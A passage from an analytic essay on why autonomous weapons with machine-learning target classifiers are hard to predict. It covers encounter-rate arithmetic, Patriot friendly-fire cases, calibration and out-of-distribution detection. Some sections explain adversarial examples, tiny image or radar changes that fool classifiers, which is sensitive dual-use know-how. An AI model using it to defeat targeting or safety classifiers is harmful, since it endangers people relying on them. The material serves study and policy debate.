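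The formula has no term for software, so it gives the same 18 per cent for a written rule and a neural network that respond to the same objects. If the network also responds to other civilian lorries, the rate goes up, and the formula still applies. The user's difficulty would then be finding out what the network responds to, which is a matter of system unpredictability.

The munition dives on the first match it finds, so it may strike an enemy radar before it reaches a protected object in its path. Suppose enemy radars appear four times as often as civilian ones. The total expected number of matches is then 1, so the chance of meeting any match is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent. One match in five is civilian, so the chance of a strike on a protected object is about 13 per cent.

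The model also assumes that objects appear independently and at a steady rate, which is not true of civilians fleeing in a convoy. If the same number of vehicles always travelled in groups of four, the munition would encounter a group in only 5 per cent of searches, but each group would contain four civilian vehicles. Other objects are already in the area when the search begins. A smaller area excludes some of them, but a shorter search may not help if the munition finds them in the first ten minutes.

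Even with these simplifications, the calculation helps in judging proposed rules. Bode and Watts recommend controls on duration and area, a ban on using autonomous loitering munitions in populated areas, and a ban on machine learning in their targeting functions. The controls on duration and area reduce two factors in the formula, and keeping the weapons out of populated areas reduces the rate. A ban on machine learning would leave the 18 per cent unchanged unless it also changed which objects the weapon responded to. This kind of uncertainty is therefore a weak reason for such a ban, though there may be other good reasons.

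Limits can also be vertical. The MU90, a torpedo that finds its own target after launch, is programmed not to operate above a certain depth, which should protect ships on the surface. Kayser and Pletsch note that some weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Setting limits for each mission seems better, because a two-hour search that is tolerable over a desert may be reckless beside a motorway.

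### Whether artillery and soldiers are any different

The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with weapons whose user applies force to a specific target at a specific time and place. It says the legal challenges of autonomous weapons do not exist with those other weapons, "or do not exist to the same degree". The claim about degree is safer, because in many ordinary attacks the attacker also does not know who will be hit.

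An artillery officer who shells a crossroads at 14.00 may not know who will be standing there. A commander who orders a platoon to clear a village and shoot anyone who resists has set something very like a target profile, an area and a period. She still does not know whom her soldiers will shoot, in which house, or when. Bode and Watts begin their discussion of unpredictability with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who wrote about friction and chance in battle long before loitering munitions existed.

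The usual reply is that a person still chooses a target or a place in these cases. This is a good reply for artillery, because the officer can ask what is at the crossroads, and the answer has to stay true only until the shell lands. The Harpy's user would have to ask the same question about every point in the search area for up to nine hours. The difference is one of degree, and a sensor-fused munition, which searches a small patch for a short time, is closer to the shell than to the Harpy.

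The reply works less well for the platoon, since the commander has chosen neither the victims nor the exact places. Its defenders have to point instead to the soldiers, who see the person in front of them before firing and can hold their fire for a reason the order didn't cover, such as a man dropping his rifle. The commander may know as little as a drone operator, but somebody has the missing information before the shot. With a mine or an autonomous Harpy, possibly nobody does. The reply succeeds in this narrower form. Commanders in war often don't know who the victims will be, but autonomous weapons are unusual because they can strike before any person has learned what the target is.

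Guided missiles are also automated, but what they will strike is usually easier to predict. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* points out that armies have long relied on automated homing, for instance in the Javelin anti-tank missile, which guides itself after launch. But the Javelin's gunner chooses the tank before firing. Bode and Watts add that homing munitions generally have very little time or space in which to search for a target.

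None of this shows that weapons with more situational uncertainty kill more civilians. A shell has no target profile and hits whoever is at the crossroads. A munition that responds only to radar signals could do less harm, even though its user knows less about where it will land.

### How machine learning enlarges the uncertainty

Older target profiles describe things that a simple sensor can detect reliably, such as a heavy weight, a radar pulse, the sound of a submarine or a fast object heading for a ship. Few civilian objects closely match any of these profiles except weight. Designers who use a learned classifier are not limited to such things, because they can train it on anything they have enough pictures of.

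Training images are becoming easier to get. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat-drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military models. The footage shows vehicles and activity on the ground in varied weather and terrain. The ICRC lists a widening range of targets and situations of use among current military trends.

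Broader profiles raise the rate in the formula. Suppose a weapon that once responded only to radar vehicles now responds to lorries in general, and the rate of matching protected objects rises from 0.01 to 0.5 per square kilometre per hour. Over 10 square kilometres and 2 hours, the expected number of encounters rises from 0.2 to 10, and at least one is practically certain. To bring the probability back down to 18 per cent, the user would have to restrict the weapon to one square kilometre for 24 minutes. The user still doesn't know the same things as before, but there are many more possibilities.

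A Ukrainian drone manufacturer has described a test with almost no target profile. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone entrepreneur, said the drones searched a defined area and nobody could watch or veto their attacks. Sizov writes that the developers found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers in the area afterwards. The story depends on the developers' own account, but if it is accurate, almost nothing except the boundary of the search area limited whom the drones could kill.

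On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts believe that the operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and left the final choice of target to its software. The Insider reports that its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but that it failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building and exploded before reaching any. The deaths are therefore not evidence that the software picked the wrong object. The operator was also not especially uncertain about the place, since she had named the station. But propane tanks are ordinary civilian objects, and when an operator sends a drone to look for them in a city, even a small error can kill civilians.

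Such uses may still be unusual. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found only partial autonomy in Ukrainian drones and described human oversight as critical in decisions to attack. Meduza likewise says that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator has chosen. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which selects its own targets, and that Russia continues to deploy it despite civilian casualties.

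Machine learning could also reduce situational uncertainty. A mine with a camera and a good classifier might ignore a tractor that would set off a pressure fuze, so on the same road it would have fewer possible victims. But uncertainty could grow if people used the better recognition to hunt for lorries in a town where no earlier autonomous weapon would have been useful.

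## Fixed neural networks whose outputs no one can foresee

Limits on area, time and target type reduce what a munition can encounter, but its operator can't infer from them how the software will respond to what it does encounter. The operator of the image-classifier version cannot foresee that response, even though the network is fixed and always gives the same image the same score.

A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Its output is foreseeable if somebody can say what it will be without running the program. Few people can say what 7,919 × 6,841 is before working it out, although the answer never changes.

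The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes knowing the process by which a system carries out its task from knowing the outcome. The ICRC argues that machine learning, including its use in image recognition, makes the process itself unpredictable, so the argument also applies to weapons that do not keep learning in the field. The wording does not quite fit a fixed network, because engineers know every calculation the network performs. They just have no shorter description of it that would let them work out the output without doing all those calculations.

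### When the same input gives different outputs

Even a frozen network is not always deterministic, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, since the format has no room for the last digit. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors split a network's long sums among many small units and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. The final score then varies in its last digits, which matters only if it is very close to the threshold. Engineers can fix the order of addition, but this usually slows the network.

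Language models also vary because they usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Setting it to 0 should remove the randomness, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how language models handle invented words, found that models running on cloud servers still varied somewhat from run to run. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32 and 36 per cent of items in two experiments. Hardware probably explains only part of this variation. A model run on a local machine with no random draws gave the same answer every time on only 49 to 58 per cent of items, so something else seems to have differed between the runs.

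The image-classifier munition makes no random draws, and rounding would rarely change its decision. Eliminating any variation from rounding would not help its operator foresee a dive.

### How training sets the boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into those that count as a match and those that don't, and the dividing line is called its decision boundary. Suppose a very simple classifier uses two measurements of a vehicle, its length and the height of its mast in metres. It calculates

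z = 0.5 × length + 1.2 × height − 8

and converts z into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The score exceeds 0.95 when z is more than about 2.94. On a chart of length against height, the boundary is a straight line, and a lorry eight metres long counts as a match if its mast is taller than about 5.8 metres.

Training produced the numbers 0.5, 1.2 and −8, which define a line that is a compromise among all the labelled examples. Nobody wrote this rule, but it fits on a card, and anyone can use it to predict what the classifier will do. Learning alone therefore does not make a weapon's software unforeseeable.

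The munition's network is much harder to predict because its inputs are pixels and it has many layers. Each layer calculates thousands of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and passes the results to the next layer. Every replacement puts a bend in the boundary. Even if the pictures are greyscale and only 64 pixels on a side, the boundary consists of a vast number of flat pieces in a space with 4,096 dimensions, one for each pixel. The labels specify which side of the boundary each of the hundred thousand training pictures should be on, but nobody decided where the boundary should run between those pictures.

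The weights completely describe what the network does. A specification separately describes what a program should do, and people can compare the program with it. The limits on the radar-rule card can serve as a specification. For the classifier, the developers have many labelled examples and the instruction "match radar vehicles", which any soldier understands but nobody can translate into pixel values.

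### Too many pictures to test

Each of the 4,096 pixels can take 256 levels of grey, so the number of possible pictures is

256^4096 = 10^(4096 × log₁₀ 256) ≈ 10^9864.

A computer that had scored a trillion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^30 of them.

This number exaggerates the problem, because almost all of these pictures look like television static, and no camera over a battlefield will ever take them. A fairer count includes only realistic scenes. With 360 viewing angles, 100 distances, 100 positions of the sun, 10 kinds of weather, 10,000 backgrounds and 100 states of camouflage or damage, there are 3.6 × 10^13 pictures of a single type of vehicle. At 1,000 pictures a second, the test would take over 1,100 years. A faster computer would shorten it, but somebody would still have to produce the pictures, and the count leaves out scenes where something,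 such as an animal, partly blocks the view of the vehicle.

Conventional programs also have too many inputs to test exhaustively. One that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department and its contractors, states that modern machine-learning models, "unlike deterministic software", cannot be exhaustively tested or easily reasoned about. The paper is wrong to contrast the two on exhaustive testing, since nobody exhaustively tests sizeable conventional programs either, and a frozen network can be just as deterministic. But it is right that networks are harder to reason about, and this difference matters more. A tester of the radar rule can send pulses at 2.89, 2.91, 3.09 and 3.11 gigahertz to check both sides of each limit. Because she has read the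 rule, she knows that a pulse at 3.0 gigahertz will have the same effect as one at 2.91. If the network gives the right answer for two similar pictures, she still cannot be sure of its answer for a picture halfway between them.

### Small changes that flip the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed how unreliable such reasoning from neighbouring pictures can be in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network had classified correctly and searched for tiny changes to the pixels that would increase its error. The changed pictures, which researchers call adversarial examples, looked the same to a person, but the network misclassified them. Other networks, including some trained on different pictures, also misclassified many of them.

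The effect arises because many small changes add up. Suppose z is a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixel values, each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel by two grey levels changes its brightness by 0.0078 and z by about 0.0004. If every pixel changes in the direction that lowers z, z falls by 1.6, which lowers a score of 0.97 to 0.87, well below the munition's threshold. If each pixel changes in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, so z typically shifts by about 0.025 and the score stays at 0.97. A test team could add random noise to pictures for months and never find a combination that lowers the score this much.

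Networks that recognise targets in radar images have the same weakness. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng and colleagues (2022) added extra radar reflections to images of military vehicles and fooled the networks classifying them. Kapusta and colleagues warn defence officials that small changes to an input may cause "chaotic changes in output" and that typically no formal theory guarantees how a model will behave.

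Adversarial examples show that a network's decision boundary can run very close to ordinary pictures, in places where no developer would have put it. They are weaker evidence about how often a weapon would go wrong by accident, because the changes that fog and dust make to an image are not chosen to cause errors, as an enemy's might be.

### Mistakes on pictures that people find easy

Armed forces publish few test results for target-recognition networks, so the best recent evidence on unprovoked mistakes comes from civilian models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer, many of them about pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted each one repeatedly.

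On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When success required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86 per cent, ranging from about 81 to 92. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less there than on text.

The fall from about 97 to 86 per cent shows that the errors were thinly spread over tasks that the models usually got right. The five best models solved every family at least once. If the models had always failed on the same 3 per cent of families and always solved the rest, their consistent score would also have been 97 per cent, and a tester could have listed the tasks to avoid. For comparison, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right 0.97^4,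 or 89 per cent, of the time.

These results transfer only partly to a munition. Some of the variation between repeated tries probably comes from random draws, which a frozen classifier does not make, so the close variants are the more relevant half of the test. Each family also started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the error rates are a poor guide to easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) aims to establish what people can solve, regardless of how models perform. Its 2,876 questions cover visual tasks from reading text to tracking objects, and it too found that models were consistently weak on tasks that people find easy.

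The ICRC said in 2019 that image-recognition systems make mistakes "that a human never would". Such mistakes are harder to predict than ordinary ones. A commander can guess that a tired lookout will confuse two similar lorries at dusk, and can plan for it, but she has no comparable sense of which images a network will misclassify.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. A verifier takes a network and a range of inputs, and tries to prove that every input in the range produces an acceptable output. A toy network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows how this works. Its score is

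max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and a score above 0.8 counts as a match. The picture x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2 scores 1.0.

If each pixel can vary by up to 0.05 in either direction, 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is 0.55 and x₂ is 0.25, which gives 0.85. The difference x₂ − x₁ stays negative, so the second term is always zero. This short calculation proves that all of the infinitely many pictures in this range score at least 0.85 and count as matches. If the pixels can vary by 0.1, the proof fails, because the picture x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.3 scores only 0.7.

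A real network has thousands or millions of these "max" steps. When the quantity inside a step could be either positive or negative, the verifier has to use a rough estimate or treat the two cases separately, and each such step doubles the number of possible combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 of these steps. By 2025 researchers were holding yearly competitions between verifiers, and the best could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. They still usually guaranteed only that the classification of one picture would stay the same if each pixel changed by no more than a few grey levels.

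For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, a guarantee that covers changes of up to two grey levels per pixel applies to 5^4096, or about 10^2863, pictures, which is more than any amount of testing could cover. But these are only one in 10^7001 of all possible pictures, and they leave out most of the changes that matter in war. For example, if the vehicle turns by a few degrees, many of its pixels change by far more than two grey levels.

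A stable answer can also be wrong. If the network wrongly gives a combine harvester a score of 0.99, a verifier may well be able to prove that every nearly identical picture of the harvester also scores above 0.95.

Katz and colleagues could prove more than stability because their networks advised aircraft on avoiding collisions using only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Engineers could therefore write down what advice was acceptable when, for example, the other aircraft was far away and much slower, and check the networks' advice across that whole range of situations. They also had a large lookup table that the networks had been built to replace.

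AI may soon make the proofs easier to find. Kelly and colleagues mention that by late 2026 AI had contributed to machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Better provers could extend guarantees to larger networks and wider ranges of pictures. But they would still need a statement to prove, and nobody can write "this picture contains a radar vehicle" in terms of pixels.

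### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq suggest that weapons running conventional software with written targeting rules can also be unpredictable to the people using them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by contrast, treats older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy as predictable because their tracking functions are simple.

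The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. Its computer classifies each object by programmed criteria, including flight path. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the second jet began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The object met all the criteria, so they fired in self-defence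 and killed both airmen in the jet.

The British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were "very broad" because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

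The other factors had little to do with the targeting software. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted identification queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler queries that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The remaining two factors were the planning of aircraft routes and misleading instructions for aircrew flying without working identification equipment.

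US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment on the Tornado and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

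On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of the investigation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

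*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), a personal account by the psychologist who led the Army laboratory's study of the accidents, describes the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When the system showed a false missile track, later attributed by the Army to electromagnetic interference, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. If Hawley is right, the software worked as its designers intended, and the officer either did not know or did not remember that it would fire.

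The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could cause a shootdown. A weapon that wrongly fires twice in two million such observations is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Yet two of the eleven American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control.

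The error surprised these crews, but colleagues who knew the Patriot's test results could have foreseen it. Hawley reports that a series of earlier operational tests had shown that the system misclassified objects in the air. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and the Army failed to include the findings in the operators' training.

### A difference of kind or of degree

The Patriot cases support the view that machine learning makes only a difference of degree. A large conventional program may have millions of lines, more than anyone can keep in mind at once. A specification can also be wrong. The Tornado met the programmed criteria, so as far as the British board could tell, the computer applied them correctly. Checking the software against those criteria would have found no error.

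However, the board could ask separately whether the computer had followed the criteria and whether the criteria were any good, two questions that merge in the case of a network. Having read the criteria, it could also say what to change and why. If the image-classifier version dived on a combine harvester, investigators could run the same picture through a copy of the network, get the same score and perhaps find out which pixels raised it most. They could not then point to a criterion and call it too broad. They might suspect that the network responds to long metal arms, but that would be their own hypothesis, which they would have to test on more pictures.

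The F/A-18 case weakens this contrast a little, since Central Command's public summary did not explain the misclassification even though the criteria were written down. Investigators can examine written criteria and still not find the explanation there.

A better objection is that the specification is missing because of the target, which people can recognise but not define in pixels, and that it would be missing without machine learning too. A programmer who wrote a vehicle recogniser by hand, with rules about edges, wheels and the proportions of a mast, would also have no complete specification of "radar vehicle" to check it against. Conversely, the collision-avoidance networks were learned but did have a specification, the table they replaced.

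The objection shows that learned software is not unique in lacking a specification, but the programmer's recogniser is still easier to predict than the network. She can read and test its intermediate rules one by one, and she can work out in advance that a crane with the right proportions will count as a match. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large network. Replacing the network with her equally accurate program would leave the operator with the same number of wrong dives, but engineers would have a much better chance of predicting which objects might cause them.

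## Unfamiliar conditions that the weapon fails to recognise

If the weapon's software could flag the objects its network will misjudge and hold fire, nobody would need to predict which objects those are. The image-classifier munition scores every picture and dives only if the score stays above 0.95. A low score could count as doubt, but a network can also give very high scores to objects unlike any in its training pictures. The tools for catching such objects tend to work worst on those that resemble a real target.

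### How battlefield pictures differ from training pictures

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. For example, developers might train a model on photographs of radar vehicles taken on a dry test range in summer. In wartime, the images may differ because snow covers the ground, fog lowers the contrast, crews hang nets over their vehicles, or a shell has torn off a mast. The enemy may also introduce a new type of radar lorry a month after training ended, and park plywood copies of the old type in a field to attract fire. A change of location alone can cause a shift. DSIAC's *A New Take on Modeling Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, an article from a US defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that goes from a dense city to a coast.

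A US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program showed how much a change of viewing angle can matter. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news story, reports that the program first received data from a sensor searching for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor searching for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

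Bad weather can also make target recognition less reliable. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, an American targeting platform, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do better, and people probably do worse in fog too. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes inputs that merely look different from inputs that contain less information about the answer. More training pictures can help a system recognise a snow-covered roof, but not a vehicle completely hidden by fog.

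Radar sees through fog, but radar classifiers can still fail in unfamiliar places. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested them mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) explains that the ground around each vehicle in MSTAR helps to identify it, so a classifier can score well by learning the ground. The study ran tests with only the background or only the vehicle visible, including on a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. It found that SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on radar images, relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did. SARATR-X also did not solve the problem of recognising vehicles when the scene changes. A classifier with this weakness could pass every test on one range and fail to recognise the same vehicles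 on another.

### Failures that are certain but unspecified

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data their developers used, and that war makes such data hard to collect. It calls the resulting failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* distinguishes mistakes found in testing from those that testing missed. Soldiers can watch for a camera sometimes confusing trees with people if testing has revealed the problem, but they have no reason to look for an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for people if no such case came up in testing.

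Self-driving cars provide some evidence for this view, and their makers have much better records of failures than armies publish. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorted crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. Half probably involved false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist and another driver hit it from behind. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed obstacles accounted for 10 per cent and bad planning for 7 per cent. Designers had anticipated only these last two groups, 17 per cent of the crashes.

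Some of these failures can be anticipated in general, so "impossible to anticipate" is a little too strong. Once cars were on real roads, engineers could see that phantom braking was common and expect more of it, even though they could not say which shadow would cause the next case. An army could likewise learn from its first hundred strikes, but some people would already have died in them.

### How a score becomes a confidence figure

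A classifier with several classes first gives each class a raw score. Suppose the raw scores for a picture are 4 for "radar vehicle", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "tank". A formula called softmax turns them into shares of 100 per cent. The share for "radar vehicle" is

exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94 per cent.

With two classes, this equals 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two raw scores.

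The shares add up to 100 per cent even when the picture shows something outside the known categories, such as a cow. A figure of 94 per cent means that "radar vehicle" fits much better than "lorry" or "tank", but all three may fit badly. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured the resulting errors on a collection of bird photographs, using a classifier built on a strong modern vision model. The classifier wrongly accepted 16 per cent of birds from unknown species as known ones. Among the unknown birds it classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, it wrongly accepted 44 per cent.

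Confidence can also be high for objects that are nothing like the training data. The simple classifier in the previous section calculated z = 0.5 × length + 1.2 × height − 8. A radar vehicle ten metres long with a six-metre mast has a z of 4.2 and a score of 0.985. A block of flats 80 metres long and 35 metres high has a z of 74, and its score differs from 1 only in the 33rd decimal place. Training fixed a line between lorries and radar vehicles, and the flats score so high because they are far from that line on the radar vehicles' side.

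*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that larger networks behave in the same way. The proof covers networks built from steps that replace negative numbers with zero, like the one in the munition. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that goes on for ever. There, the gap between the highest raw score and the others grows in proportion to distance, so confidence approaches 100 per cent. This holds for almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same slope in that region.

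The theorem does not directly apply to pictures, since no pixel can be brighter than white, but Hein and colleagues found that image networks could still be highly confident about noise. Training networks on both real pictures and noise, and requiring low confidence on the noise, greatly reduced their confidence on noise and on some unrelated sets of pictures. Error on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a "none of these" class and proves that it outweighs the original classes far from the training data. These remedies should help with the block of flats, but the bird experiment suggests that a civilian lorry with a folded crane is harder because it resembles the real targets.

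### Measuring and repairing calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 100 pictures with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 of the labels should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network from the 1990s with a newer one of 110 layers. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

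They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a classifier is 98 per cent confident about 600 pictures and gets 93 per cent of them right, and is 80 per cent confident about another 400 and gets 70 per cent right. The error is

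0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The average doesn't show the worse group's gap, so for high-risk uses Guo and colleagues recommend also looking at the largest gap, which is 0.10 here. In the Air Force test, the gap was about 0.65.

The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number before softmax. Dividing 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "radar vehicle" from 94 to 74 per cent. The order of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the divisor using labelled pictures kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most datasets, but they assumed that those pictures and the later test pictures came from the same source. If the Air Force had calibrated its program on oblique views, the repair might have worked perfectly for those views without showing whether the program's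 confidence was reliable for near-vertical ones.

More recent image models are better calibrated, but the repairs still have this limitation. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) applied several of them to recent models and found that they worked well on familiar pictures and on slightly corrupted ones. As the shift became more severe, the benefit shrank, and for some models the repaired confidence was less accurate than the original. Even then, the newer models remained better calibrated than older ones. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, seem to be more robust. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* describes a large 2019 comparison in which ensembles kept their calibration under shift better than a single network repaired after training.

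### Ways to detect unfamiliar objects

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data, whatever class they appear to belong to. The method that needs the least computation reuses the classifier's confidence and flags any input below a threshold. A variant called the energy score uses information that is lost when the softmax function converts the classifier's raw scores into confidence. A picture with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 and another with scores of 0, −3 and −4 both receive 94 per cent confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy method takes the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 4.1 for the first picture and 0.1 for the second. The lower value suggests that the second picture contains little evidence for any class.

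Distance methods use the network's internal description of a picture instead of its final scores. They flag a new picture if its description is far from those of even the most similar stored training pictures. This should work for the block of flats. It works less well for a classifier that has learned the background, since a tractor on the familiar test range may look closer to the training pictures than a real radar vehicle in snow.

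A third approach models what familiar inputs look like, for example by learning to compress and rebuild them, and flags inputs that fit the model badly. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports good results in detecting radar targets under various kinds of noise. *GEPC* (2026) tested a related method on radar images of the sea, treating empty water as familiar and ships as unfamiliar. In that experiment, a warning indicated a ship, whereas in a munition's classifier the same warning would be a reason not to strike the ship. Neither detector could distinguish a warship from a ferry.

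Developers can also train systems to reject unfamiliar targets. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025), a paper with two co-authors from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes combining many radar classifiers to classify known targets and reject "confusers", which are targets absent from training. The classifiers were trained on simulated images because real radar images are costly and no dataset covers every slight deviation in live use. Simulation can add variety cheaply, but it covers only the variations that developers thought to include.

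Researchers often score these detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar object as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not take into account the threshold a weapon needs for giving warnings, or the frequency of unfamiliar objects, which heavily affects how reliable those warnings are.

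### What the impossibility results assume

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They showed that if a training method sees only familiar examples but has to cope with every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, it is not guaranteed to approach the best available detector as the number of examples grows.

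The proof uses cases where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. In thick haze, a familiar radar vehicle and an unfamiliar civilian lorry may produce the same picture. A detector should accept the radar vehicle and flag the lorry, but it can't do both when the pictures are identical, so any detector must compromise. The best compromise depends on how common the unfamiliar lorries are, which can't be learned from pictures of familiar vehicles.

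Fang and colleagues also proved a negative result for data that never overlap, under three further assumptions. First, every possible input would be flagged by at least one of the available detectors. Second, there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector may accept as familiar. Third, the family of detectors has limited flexibility, meaning that it cannot sort more than a certain number of points in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first and third assumptions.

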